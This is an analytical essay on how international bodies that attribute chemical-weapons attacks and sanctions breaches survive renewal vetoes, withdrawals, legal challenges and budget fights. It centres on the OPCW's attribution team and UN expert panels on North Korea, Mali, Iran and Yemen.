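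Members used this route after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. In November 2019 they added Novichok nerve agents to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. Two years is slow for a fast-moving technology, but a formal amendment could have taken far longer or failed. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* still called for further updates to verification, including through the Convention's 2028 review.

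Members can always use the simplified procedure to change the schedules, but otherwise it covers only administrative and technical matters. The drafters also excluded the part of the annex on challenge inspections, so that a two-thirds majority could not weaken or expand these inspections by calling the change technical. This protects the bargain between states, but it also means that a single vote against can block a change to details such as the 108-hour limit.

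Under the test-ban treaty, members can change the number of monitoring stations through a simplified procedure, but adding a new monitoring technology requires a full amendment. The treaty mentions satellite monitoring as a possibility worth examining, yet a single vote against could keep it out of the monitoring system. An attribution clause would be easier to keep current if the article contained only the power to investigate and name violators, and an annex held the methods, types of evidence and equipment lists. Governments could then update the methods without reopening the question of whether to investigate.

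### Refusing to join, and leaving

Even a well-drafted clause is useless if the states that matter don't join the treaty. No direct comparison of how a treaty's depth affects its membership settles how serious this risk is, and the evidence from individual treaties is mixed.

The CWC is the most encouraging case because it shows that a demanding treaty can attract members as fast as a shallow one. It requires members to accept inspections almost anywhere, and its 193 parties represent 98% of the world's population, by the Clingendael Spectator's count. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997 with 87 parties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 required much less. It banned the use of chemical weapons in war but had no formal means of verification, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Even so, the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

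But this comparison is weak evidence about attribution. The CWC gave states reasons to join that the Protocol did not, including the destruction of rivals' stockpiles and easier trade in some chemicals among members. Its members also agreed to let inspectors in, which is easier to accept than a standing team whose task is to name governments publicly.

The test-ban treaty shows the opposite risk. It enters into force only after 44 listed states have ratified it, and in 2025, nearly three decades after its adoption, several of them still had not done so, so its on-site inspections have never been available. This condition explains much of the delay, because any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone else. The CWC needed 65 ratifications, which could come from any states. Intrusive verification is not the obvious reason for the delay, since many of the American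 senators who rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 complained that its verification was too weak.

Members can also leave. A party to the test-ban treaty may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk. It must give six months' notice and explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council. The CWC sets a similar test but requires only 90 days' notice. The IAEA Statute now allows any member to withdraw by written notice, without giving a reason.

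Withdrawing from the treaty threatens an inquiry less than refusing to renew its mandate. The inquiry stays open for the other members, and investigators can keep working with evidence from outside the departing state. That state also gives up its vote and the treaty's other benefits. Leaving attracts suspicion too, although North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 shows that a determined government may leave anyway.

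The notice period gives investigators some time. A test-ban inspection team must arrive within six days of the request and can stay for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension. Even the longest inspection would end within about 136 days, before a withdrawal announced on the day of the request took effect. Attribution is slower. The IIT needed about ten months to produce its first report, so a government that gave 90 days' notice when the investigation opened would have left the CWC long before the findings appeared.

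Drafters could close part of this gap by requiring a state that withdraws to keep cooperating with investigations into anything that happened while it was a member. The IAEA Statute offers a limited precedent, because a state that leaves the agency remains bound by the project agreements it has already signed. A continuing duty to cooperate would give investigators a legal basis to keep requesting access and other governments a reason to treat a refusal as a breach, though it would not force a former member to let investigators in.

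## How often renewal fails, and whether the threat changes findings

Blocking a renewal has much milder consequences for a state than leaving a treaty, and Russia closed the JIM in 2017 by blocking its renewal. But one closure is weak evidence about renewal in general. Four more investigative bodies lost renewal votes between 2021 and 2026, not all for the same reason.

Three of them were panels of experts, small teams that investigate breaches of UN sanctions for the Security Council. Their reports name the governments, companies and ships involved, which is close to attribution. The fourth, the Group of Eminent Experts on Yemen, investigated abuses in Yemen's war for the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states.

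### Four lost votes

| Body and date of vote | Rule for renewal | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents' stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen experts, October 2021 | More votes for than against | 18 | 21 | 7 | The group had spread misinformation | No successor at the time |
| Mali panel, August 2023 | Nine votes and no veto | 13 | 1 | 1 | The panel had become a tool of foreign influence | The sanctions ended too |
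| North Korea panel, March 2024 | Nine votes and no veto | 13 | 1 | 1 | The panel was failing and the sanctions were out of date | A monitoring team of 11 countries |
| Iran panel, September 2026 | Nine votes and no veto | 11 | 2 | 2 | The sanctions no longer existed | An American plan for a new panel |

The North Korea panel lasted the longest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Council created it in 2009, with eight members appointed by the Secretary-General. The Council renewed it every year from 2010 to 2023, but Russia vetoed the next renewal on 28 March 2024, while China abstained. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) records Russia's arguments that the panel had stopped doing its job and that the sanctions burdened North Koreans without achieving their aims. Russia wanted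 the sanctions themselves, which have no end date, to need renewal every year.

Other members suspected a different motive. The veto came weeks after the panel said it was investigating reported arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang, according to *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024). Russia vetoed the draft even though it partly met Russia's complaint by saying the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by April 2025. The veto left every sanction in place and removed only the panel that reported on breaches, which is odd given that Russia's main objection was to the sanctions.

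Russia had drawn the same distinction over Mali in August 2023. The panel there had just reported that Mali's foreign security partners, presumably Russia's Wagner Group, were using violence against women to spread terror. Mali's government wanted the sanctions lifted. Russia vetoed a French and Emirati draft to extend both the sanctions and the panel, then proposed its own draft to keep the sanctions for one last year but abolish the panel at once. No other member voted for Russia's draft, so both the sanctions and the panel ended.

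The Human Rights Council ended the Yemen experts' mandate without a veto, by voting 21 to 18 against renewal. Renewal would have passed 20 to 19 if two opponents had switched sides. The experts had reported possible war crimes by all sides, including the coalition led by Saudi Arabia. Bahrain, a coalition member with a seat on the Council, accused them of spreading misinformation.

An open-ended mandate would not have protected the Yemen experts much better, because the 21 states that voted against renewal could have voted 21 to 18 to close the group. A few might have hesitated, since they would have had to propose the closure openly. But where a simple majority decides, whether a mandate continues or ends by default affects the result only if the vote is tied or nobody forces one. The default matters far more under a veto or a two-thirds rule. In the Mali and North Korea votes, a single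 veto ended mandates that thirteen of the Council's fifteen members had voted to renew, because the mandates expired unless the Council acted.

### Iran's panel, which never started work

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the default for sanctions but not for the people who monitor them. Its "snapback" clause let a participant notify the Security Council of serious non-performance by Iran, after which UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025. The Council failed to adopt resolutions preserving the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

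A panel of experts came back with the Iran sanctions, but it had only a one-year mandate, and the Council had to agree on its members by consensus. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed names, but the Council never approved them, as Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the panel's mandate for another year. The mandate expired later that month, before the panel had investigated anything.

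Russia's stated legal objection was that the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired on 18 October 2025, taking the whole subject off the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The European governments and their supporters answer that the snapback was valid, so only the paragraphs suspending sanctions had expired, as Security Council Report (2026) explains. This dispute was already a year old when the Council voted on renewal. In March 2026 the Council had voted on whether to hold a meeting on Iran at all, and the result was 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, as in September.

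The panel had made no findings, so none can have provoked this veto. An American diplomat, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Her colleague Mike Waltz alleged that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. If that is true, Russia had reason to fear an investigation before it began. But Russia would have voted the same way on its legal argument, so the case cannot show which motive mattered more.

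The Iran case also counts against relying on standing mandates alone. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the sanctions committee the panel was meant to assist has no fixed term. But the committee had not met in the year since its return, because China and Russia deny that it exists. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) describes this deadlock and reports that the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council for breaching its safeguards obligations. Russia voted against the referral but could not veto it. Iran was still denying the inspectors access.

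### Replacements outside the UN

Eleven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea, founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to do the North Korea panel's work. In its first report, the team wrote that the veto had left the world without an effective way to monitor and report on breaches. The report came out on 29 May 2025, thirteen months after the panel's mandate expired, and covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which the panel had begun working on before the veto.

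The team published a second report in October 2025, on North Korea's cyber operations and its IT workers abroad. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called it one of the most comprehensive overviews of the country's cyber activity. The team drew on governments' submissions, intelligence from private companies and open sources. In September 2026 it published a report on North Korean labour abroad, estimating that the labour earned up to $800 million in 2025, according to Newsroom America (2026). A replacement can therefore produce serious work, and Russia has no vote on whether the team continues or what it publishes.

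The team has less authority than the panel had. Some Council members apparently think it lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), which suggests adding members and better explaining how the team works. North Korea calls the team's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* reports. Pyongyang attacked the UN panel too, but a team drawn entirely from the United States and its partners is easier to dismiss. The team's eleven member countries themselves used the September 2026 report to urge the Council to bring the panel back.

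A similar team may follow for Iran. In June 2026 Liberia proposed a temporary reporting mechanism led by the UN Secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. After the veto, the United States chose an option that didn't rely on the UN's own staff. Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was seeking partners for a multilateral body, but Waltz had not said how it would work.

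States replaced the JIM and the North Korea panel because several rich and powerful governments cared about what they were investigating and had intelligence to contribute. Mali and Yemen got no comparable team when their investigations closed. Victims of a conflict that interests those governments less cannot count on a replacement.

### The arithmetic of survival

If each renewal fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, a body survives *n* renewals with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For example, if the risk of failure were 10% at each annual renewal, the body would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals.

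| Chance that any one renewal fails | Survives 5 renewals | Survives 10 renewals | Survives 20 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A body with a 5% risk of losing its renewal vote each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and at a 10% risk the chance is only 35%. Longer terms help because they mean fewer votes. At the 10% risk, moving from one-year to two-year terms would raise the chance from 35% to 59%, provided the longer term did not make each vote harder to win.

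Independence is a poor assumption, though, because the risk of failure depends on what the investigators have found. Suppose a renewal fails 1% of the time in an ordinary year, but 50% of the time after a finding against a veto holder or its ally. A body that makes no such finding has a 90% chance of surviving ten renewals. One such finding reduces the chance to 46%, and findings in two separate years reduce it to 23%. An average across all three bodies would hide that most of the risk falls on the two that made such findings.

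These probabilities are invented, and a hostile finding does not always end a mandate. Russia renewed the JIM in 2016 after the investigators had blamed Syrian forces three times. The North Korea panel was renewed fourteen times. A body with a constant 5% risk of non-renewal at each vote would last that long about half the time, but the panel's risk was not constant. Russia had much more to lose from its work in 2024, when Russia was accused of buying North Korean weapons, than in 2010.

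Several investigations can close within a few years, even after a decade of routine renewals, because one government's change of policy may endanger every mandate it can veto. Russia cast a veto in all three of the Security Council votes since 2023. Locetta describes these vetoes as part of a wider effort to prevent expert monitoring, and says states have also delayed or refused the appointment of experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic.

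### Mandates that outlasted their critics

The Human Rights Council created its Commission of Inquiry on Syria in August 2011. The commission accused Assad's forces of crimes against humanity and also reported on abuses by rebel groups. Russia and China regularly opposed it, but neither has a veto in the Human Rights Council. Members renewed it about once a year, including in April 2025, after Assad had fallen. A renewable mandate can therefore survive many hostile findings if the accused government's allies are a minority and the voting rule doesn't let that minority block renewal.

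The commission's record also shows how much the estimated failure rate depends on which cases are counted. Before their final votes, the North Korea panel had been renewed fourteen times, the Mali panel five times, the Yemen experts three times, the JIM once (leaving out its short extension) and the revived Iran panel never. With the five failed votes, that makes 28 votes and a failure rate of 18%. But these bodies were included because their renewals eventually failed. Adding the Syria commission's roughly fifteen renewals lowers the rate to about 12%, and adding the sanctions panels that the Security Council renews without much argument would lower it further.

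The cases here show that a single state can close an inquiry that nearly all the other members support, but they are too few to establish how often this happens. A better estimate would require counting every renewal vote on every investigative body and separating those that followed a finding against a veto holder or its ally.

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism does not need renewal votes. It allows the Secretary-General to investigate when a member state reports the use of chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly asked for such investigations in 1987. The mechanism has no permanent team, so the Secretary-General calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. Secretaries-General used it in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, when the team confirmed a sarin attack in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. That team's mandate was to establish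 whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres to organise a review of the mechanism's 1989 rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They pointed out that nobody had updated its core principles and procedures since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. The argument is reasonable on its face, since the rules are older than the Chemical Weapons Convention and forensic science has changed a great deal.

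There is reason for caution about the aim, because the signatories include China and all five states that proposed amendments to the OPCW's attribution decision in June 2018. If the mechanism had needed renewal by the Security Council, Russia or China could have demanded a revision as a condition of renewing it. Because it has no end date, the eighteen signatories have to persuade other governments to revise it, and it remains available in the meantime.

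The mechanism's long life is weak evidence that standing mandates for attribution can survive. Governments seldom use it, and it did not name the attacker in its best-known case, so they have had little reason to try to close it.

### Whether investigators soften their findings

The threat of non-renewal could also affect an inquiry that is always renewed. In the invented example above, a body that dropped its one finding against a powerful state would raise its chance of surviving ten renewals from 46% to 90%. Investigators who believed in their work might persuade themselves that leaving out one name was worth it. They could also choose safer cases, delay a report until after the vote, or say the evidence was inconclusive when it was not.

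The negotiations over the North Korea panel in early 2024 show how a renewal deadline creates pressure on reporting. China wanted to drop the panel's midterm report and to require the sanctions committee to endorse each report before the Council received it. Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so the endorsement requirement would have let any Council member hold up a report about itself. Most members opposed both proposals, but according to Security Council Report, the final draft made the midterm report confidential, with an oral briefing for the rest of the UN's members.

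Successive drafts weakened South Korea's proposal on incident reports. Some of the panel's members had questioned whether they had the authority to write separate reports on North Korean missile launches, and South Korea wanted the resolution to confirm that they did. The American drafters changed the text so that it only encouraged such reports. After China and Russia objected, the text asked the panel only to keep the committee "informed" of breaches and did not mention reports on particular incidents.

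The concessions governments made before the vote concerned who would see reports and what form those reports would take. Nobody has shown that the panel changed a conclusion to win renewal. Russia vetoed the draft anyway, so the panel was not renewed and the concessions never took effect.

An earlier dispute is closer to a case of a softened finding. In September 2018 Nikki Haley accused the North Korea panel of giving in to Russian pressure and altering a report that described sanctions breaches involving Russians. The United States blocked publication of the amended version. If Haley was right, outside pressure did change what the investigators wrote. But the episode does not show that fear of losing a renewal vote was the cause. The panel's mandate had about seven months left, and Russia could also press it through the sanctions committee, as it could have pressed a panel with no end date.

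Two bodies show little sign of having been intimidated by an approaching renewal vote. The JIM blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun three weeks before its mandate expired, after Russia had already vetoed one extension. The North Korea panel disclosed its inquiry into Russian arms transfers shortly before it needed Russia's consent to renew its mandate.

However, softening is least likely to appear in these cases. Investigators who refuse to tone down their findings are more likely to provoke a veto, and the veto brings attention to their work. A team that quietly drops a finding gets its renewal, and outsiders have no reason to investigate. The closures are therefore not evidence that softening is rare. To detect softening, researchers would need early drafts, testimony from the investigators, or a second inquiry into the same events by people who did not face a renewal vote.

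The IIT may eventually provide a comparison of that last kind. None of its first five reports covered the Kafr Zita attack of 18 April 2014, which the JIM had left undecided. If the IIT names a perpetrator using evidence that the JIM already had, the JIM may have been too cautious, though a different standard of proof could also explain the result. If the IIT instead relies on documents recovered after Assad's fall, its finding will be of little use in judging whether the renewal vote influenced the JIM.

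## Whether a majority may add attribution to an existing treaty

The IIT doesn't face renewal votes because OPCW members gave it an open-ended mandate in June 2018. Russia and Syria argued at the time that a majority of members could not do this. If they were right, the team has never had lawful authority, no matter how careful its work has been, and governments may disregard its findings.

### The objection from Russia and Syria

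The main argument, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), has four steps:

1. An organisation created by a treaty can act only within the powers its members gave it in that treaty.
2. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives none of the OPCW's organs the power to say who broke it.
3. Members can add such a power only by amending the Convention under Article XV.
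4. The Conference added it by an ordinary decision, so the decision is invalid.

The third step matters because 24 states voted against the decision, so it would have failed as an amendment. The ministry also complained that the decision created commitments that states had not accepted when they signed.

In *Explanation of Vote*, Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), likewise said that no provision of the Convention supported the decision. He objected to giving a technical and scientific organisation authority to conduct "penal and legal investigations". Ecuador, which was not among the 24 states that voted no, argued that members should adopt any decision that might imply an amendment by consensus.

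Russia's second argument is that attribution belongs to the UN Security Council. The ministry wrote that "only the UN Security Council has the prerogative to take coercive measures" against states, and it called attribution a major element of that power. In November 2026, according to TASS, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Conference that certain countries had set up an "illegitimate mechanism" for Syria and were encroaching on the powers of the Council and its sanctions committees.

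The two arguments are hard to reconcile. By pointing to Article XV, Russia accepted that OPCW members could lawfully amend the treaty to give the organisation the power to attribute responsibility. If that power belonged to the Security Council alone, an amendment could not give it to the OPCW.

### What the articles allow

In the preamble to the decision, OPCW members cited four paragraphs of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article VIII, which sets out the powers of the organisation's organs. They also cited a paragraph from the part of the Verification Annex titled *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*.

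| Provision | Operative words | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article VIII, paragraph 19 | The Conference may "take decisions on any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" | A decision about chemical attacks, once a member raises the subject | Whether the Conference can give the Secretariat a new kind of task |
| Article VIII, paragraph 20 | The Conference "shall review compliance" | Examining whether a state used chemical weapons | Whether staff can make the findings |
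| Article VIII, paragraph 37 | The Secretariat performs "functions delegated to it by the Conference" | Handing an investigation to staff | Whether the Conference had this power to delegate |
| Article VIII, paragraph 40 | The Secretariat reports "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" | Telling the Executive Council that a state may have used chemical weapons | Whether staff can open an inquiry, since the duty covers only doubts that arise during verification |
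| Verification Annex, Part XI, paragraph 26 | Inspectors report information that "might serve to identify the origin" of the weapons used | Reporting chemical clues to where a weapon came from | Who used the weapon |

The best argument for the decision combines paragraphs 20 and 37. The Convention bans the use of chemical weapons and requires the Conference to review compliance. In a civil war, the Conference cannot tell whether a government complied until someone establishes which side carried out an attack. It can therefore look into that question and delegate the work to the Secretariat.

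Oddly, the preamble mentions only the part of paragraph 37 about verification, not the clause on delegated functions. The omission does not remove a power the Convention contains, but it left the decision's supporters relying on the weaker half of the paragraph.

The drafters instead relied on the word "origin". They told the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons, wording that echoes Part XI. But a weapon's origin does not necessarily show who used it. At Khan Shaykhun, tracing the sarin ingredient to Syria's stockpile did not show who had released the gas.

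Part XI also applies only to investigations that begin under Article IX or X, which cover challenge inspections and requests for assistance. Bertha (2021) describes the Syrian inquiries as ad hoc mechanisms outside the Convention's regime. Paragraph 26 is therefore not a direct legal basis for the IIT, but it shows that the Convention's negotiators expected inspectors to report evidence that pointed towards a culprit.

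### The argument that the Conference chose the wrong organ

Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the most detailed legal criticism in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, concluding that the decision was *ultra vires* (beyond the organisation's powers). He goes less far than Russia, accepting that attribution may not be inherently outside the OPCW's competence and that paragraph 20 could arguably let the Conference set up its own attribution body. His main complaint is that the Conference gave the job to the Secretariat.

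In his reading, the Secretariat prepares, assists and advises, but has no power to determine responsibility. Only the Conference can create subsidiary organs. Doubts about compliance are supposed to go from the Secretariat to the Executive Council and then perhaps to the Conference, but the decision sent them back to the Secretariat. He calls this a "blank cheque" because the Conference set no clear means to control the inquiry.

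Parts of this criticism are weak. Orakhelashvili argues that verification concerns the possession of chemical weapons, not their use, yet all of Part XI is about investigating alleged use. It lets inspectors take samples from munitions and victims, interview witnesses and visit hospitals. The International Peace Institute (2017) had already described OPCW investigations as establishing whether anyone had used chemical weapons in violation of the Convention. Orakhelashvili also argues against the decision by pointing out that the OPCW created no attribution body after chemical attacks in Iraq in the early 1990s, but the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

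The wrong-organ argument is stronger, but he quotes the clause on delegated functions without explaining what that clause would cover if not a task like this one. The Council also kept its role. According to *Strengthening Global Regimes* (Anthony 2020), the Council accepted the key findings of the team's first report in July 2020. The Council itself then found that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons.

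Syria's complaint about penal investigations is weak, because the IIT does not decide criminal liability. But the decision was vaguely worded, so the team had to define "perpetrators" itself. Anthony reports that it chose a broad definition, covering everyone directly or indirectly involved in using chemical weapons.

Lawyers have not agreed on this question. While Orakhelashvili rejects the mandate, Sossai (2019), in *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*, examines the legal basis for reading the Convention as allowing the OPCW to identify perpetrators in Syria and elsewhere. Meier (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*, argues on policy rather than legal grounds. He calls the decision logical because the OPCW is the international body best qualified to investigate, but warns that the decision shifts the boundary between technical verification and political judgement.

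### Implied powers

An international organisation can have powers that its founding treaty does not mention. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949). After the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte was assassinated in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation for harm to its agents. The UN Charter did not provide for such claims, but the Court held that the UN also had powers that arose "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The UN had to send agents on dangerous missions, and they could not work independently without its protection, so it had to be able to bring claims for them.

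The test is whether the organisation needs the unwritten power to perform a duty in the treaty. Green Hackworth, one of the dissenting judges, wanted a stricter test, under which the unwritten power had to be needed to exercise a power the treaty expressly granted.

The 2018 decision arguably passes even Hackworth's version, because reviewing compliance is one of the Conference's express powers. It is harder to show that attribution by the OPCW was necessary and not just useful. The organisation had worked for two decades without it, and the Security Council had provided the JIM. Supporters can answer that the JIM had closed by June 2018. But the OPCW's need arose because of that closure, whereas the UN needed to protect its agents from the start.

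The Court refused to imply a power in 1996, when the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would be lawful. The WHO deals with health, and the Court reasoned that the health effects of a nuclear weapon are the same whether or not its use is legal. An organisation cannot use implied powers to act outside the field its members assigned to it. This limit causes the OPCW little difficulty, since the use of chemical weapons is at the centre of its field.

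Orakhelashvili also cites the same opinion for the point that a resolution can satisfy every voting rule and still exceed an organisation's powers. Therefore, neither the two-thirds majority of 2018 nor Russia's complaint that 111 of the 193 members did not vote for the decision shows whether it was lawful.

The doctrine is less helpful in answering the wrong-organ argument, because it can show that the OPCW has a power but not which organ may use it. The decision's supporters need the delegation clause for that. On balance they have the better argument about Syria, because the Conference must review compliance and can delegate functions. But they have to infer the power from general words, which a court could reasonably read more narrowly.

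### Whether attribution belongs to the Security Council

The Soviet Union made a similar objection to UN peacekeeping. It refused to pay for forces in the Middle East and the Congo, arguing that only the Security Council could authorise them. In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the International Court of Justice advised that the Council's responsibility for peace and security was "primary" but not exclusive. The General Assembly could recommend peacekeeping, but only the Council could order coercive action against a state.

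Naming an attacker is on the permitted side of that line because it does not freeze assets, authorise force or oblige other states to act. Orakhelashvili concedes that creating a body to ascertain liability is not an enforcement action and so is not inherently within the Security Council's monopoly. Other UN practice supports him, since the Human Rights Council's inquiry accused Assad's forces of crimes without the Security Council's permission.

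Russia's complaint about sanctions committees would better fit the measures that followed attribution, such as the Conference's 2023 restrictions on chemical transfers to Syria, which look more like sanctions than a finding of responsibility does. Even there, the Convention gives the Conference some authority. Meier notes that the Conference may recommend collective measures in conformity with international law, although enforcement remains the Council's responsibility.

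Orakhelashvili also doubts that a body can attribute violations effectively without the Council's binding powers. The OPCW cannot order cooperation as the Council did for the JIM, so it has to rely on its members' duty under the Convention to assist the Secretariat. That duty covers attribution only if attribution is a lawful function, so a government that rejects the decision will also deny that it has to assist.

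### What the dispute cost

Orakhelashvili concludes that states have no obligation to cooperate with the IIT or accept its findings. Assad's government refused the team access, although it had earlier given logbooks to the JIM and let it visit Shayrat airbase. The lack of a Council order may explain part of this change. But by 2019 the JIM had blamed Syrian forces for four attacks, which gave the government a reason to refuse whatever the legal position.

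Syria's position changed with its government. Its representative told the Security Council in January 2026 that the OPCW had made eight deployments to 23 sites with unrestricted access, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Al-jnaidi reports that a Syrian minister told the Conference that by November the authorities had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped the OPCW interview witnesses. This cooperation covers the whole former weapons programme, not just the IIT's cases, but it suggests that the former government was a bigger obstacle than the legal dispute.

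The damage to relations among members is easier to see. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, called the creation of the IIT a step in the right direction that had drawbacks. Meier writes that OPCW members had never before made such a radical change to the organisation's procedures by majority vote. In November 2018 they failed to agree on a final document for their review conference, which assessed how the Convention was working. They disagreed about chemical weapons use in Syria, the JIM and attribution, according to Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*. Syria opposed any mention of the JIM's findings. These disagreements began before the June decision, so the decision can't account for all of the failure.

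The Secretariat has also avoided stretching the mandate. In a document for the November 2025 Conference, the OPCW (2025) stated that it was for the political organs to decide, case by case, whether to set up an independent system to identify perpetrators outside Syria. Even Russia uses the Secretariat's technical services. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* reports that in July 2025 Russia requested a mission to help investigate Ukraine's alleged use of toxic chemicals. This is consistent with Russia's legal position, because a state can accept help with samples while denying that the OPCW may name the attacker.

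Despite the dispute, OPCW members acted on the IIT's findings when they suspended Syria's rights. It is less clear how much courts have used the findings. A criminal court would have to assess the evidence for itself, and might give less weight to the team's legal basis than to the quality of its samples and witness statements.

Orakhelashvili cites no tribunal ruling on whether the decision was valid, and neither did Tarabrin in the remarks TASS quoted six years later. The tribunal that ruled for Brendan Whelan dealt with disciplinary action against him, not the IIT's mandate. Opponents have no easy way to get a ruling. Under Article XIV of the Convention, the Conference or the Executive Council can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it, but opponents would have to win a vote first.

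Years of practice do not settle the question either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can guide a treaty's interpretation if it establishes the parties' agreement. Russia continues to object, which makes such agreement hard to claim. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions adopted without Japan's support as an agreed interpretation of the whaling convention.

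### What clear wording would settle

An express clause would remove most of Russia's objections. If a treaty required the secretariat to investigate suspected violations and identify those responsible, nobody could call attribution a disguised amendment or say the wrong organ was doing it. Members' duty to cooperate would clearly cover the investigators. Members would also have no legal ground for withholding their share of the cost, whereas Orakhelashvili argues that under the current treaty, spending on the IIT is not a valid OPCW expense.

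The clause would have to be specific, because general words such as "review compliance" were already in the Convention in 2018 and did not prevent the dispute. The drafters would need to name the body that investigates, define "perpetrator", and say whether the power covers events before the treaty took effect. They could also state that attribution does not affect the Security Council's powers, which would answer the charge of encroachment without giving the investigators power to enforce their findings.

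Under any treaty wording, an accused government could still call an inquiry politicised, as Syria did, or dispute the evidence. A treaty also cannot oblige states that never joined it to cooperate. One of Orakhelashvili's better questions is what happens if the secretariat reaches a wrong conclusion and the members cannot form a majority to correct it. Granting the power to attribute violations would not resolve this, so a treaty would also need a separate procedure for reviewing findings.

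## Whether permanence only moves the pressure to money, appointments and access

Even a body with a lasting and undisputed mandate needs money, staff and evidence. A government that cannot end the mandate may try to cut off one of these instead. If that works as well as blocking a renewal, a standing mandate protects investigators much less than it appears to.

### Refusing the budget

The Conference adopts the OPCW's budget under the same two-thirds rule as its other substantive decisions. The Executive Council, whose voting rule is stricter, considers the draft first. In October 2018 the Council's vote on the 2019 budget fell just short of the required majority, according to CBW Events, which publishes reports on OPCW meetings. The draft still went to the Conference.

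Blocking a budget takes far fewer votes than repealing a mandate. Suppose 106 states vote, as they did in June 2018. Repealing the IIT's mandate would take 71 votes. Adopting a budget also takes 71, so 36 states could block the budget that funds the team and the rest of the OPCW, though they could not repeal the mandate by themselves.

Russia and Iran tried this in November 2018. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, had asked for a 2019 budget of just under €70 million, 3.6% more than the year before. Gulf Times reported that between €2 million and €2.5 million of it would pay part of the new team's costs. Russia and Iran insisted on a vote, the first on a budget in the OPCW's history. According to Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks*, they also proposed a series of amendments, all of which failed. The budget then passed by 99 votes to 27.

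The dispute returned a year later with the same outcome, as Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* reports.

| Vote | For | Against | Needed to adopt | Votes against that would have blocked it at the same turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018, budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 84 | 43 |
| November 2019, budget for 2020 | 106 | 19 | 84 | 42 |

In 2018 the opponents would have won if 16 supporters had changed sides. In 2019 they would have needed 23.

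The budget of November 2018 won 17 more votes than the attribution decision had won in June. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Aleksandr Shulgin, blamed pressure and an "unprecedented disinformation campaign" by Western governments, according to Topky's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019*. He denied that Russia wanted to deprive the OPCW of its budget, and said that Russia and its allies would have supported one without money for attribution. A simpler explanation is that some governments doubted the IIT but did not want the whole organisation to run out of money.

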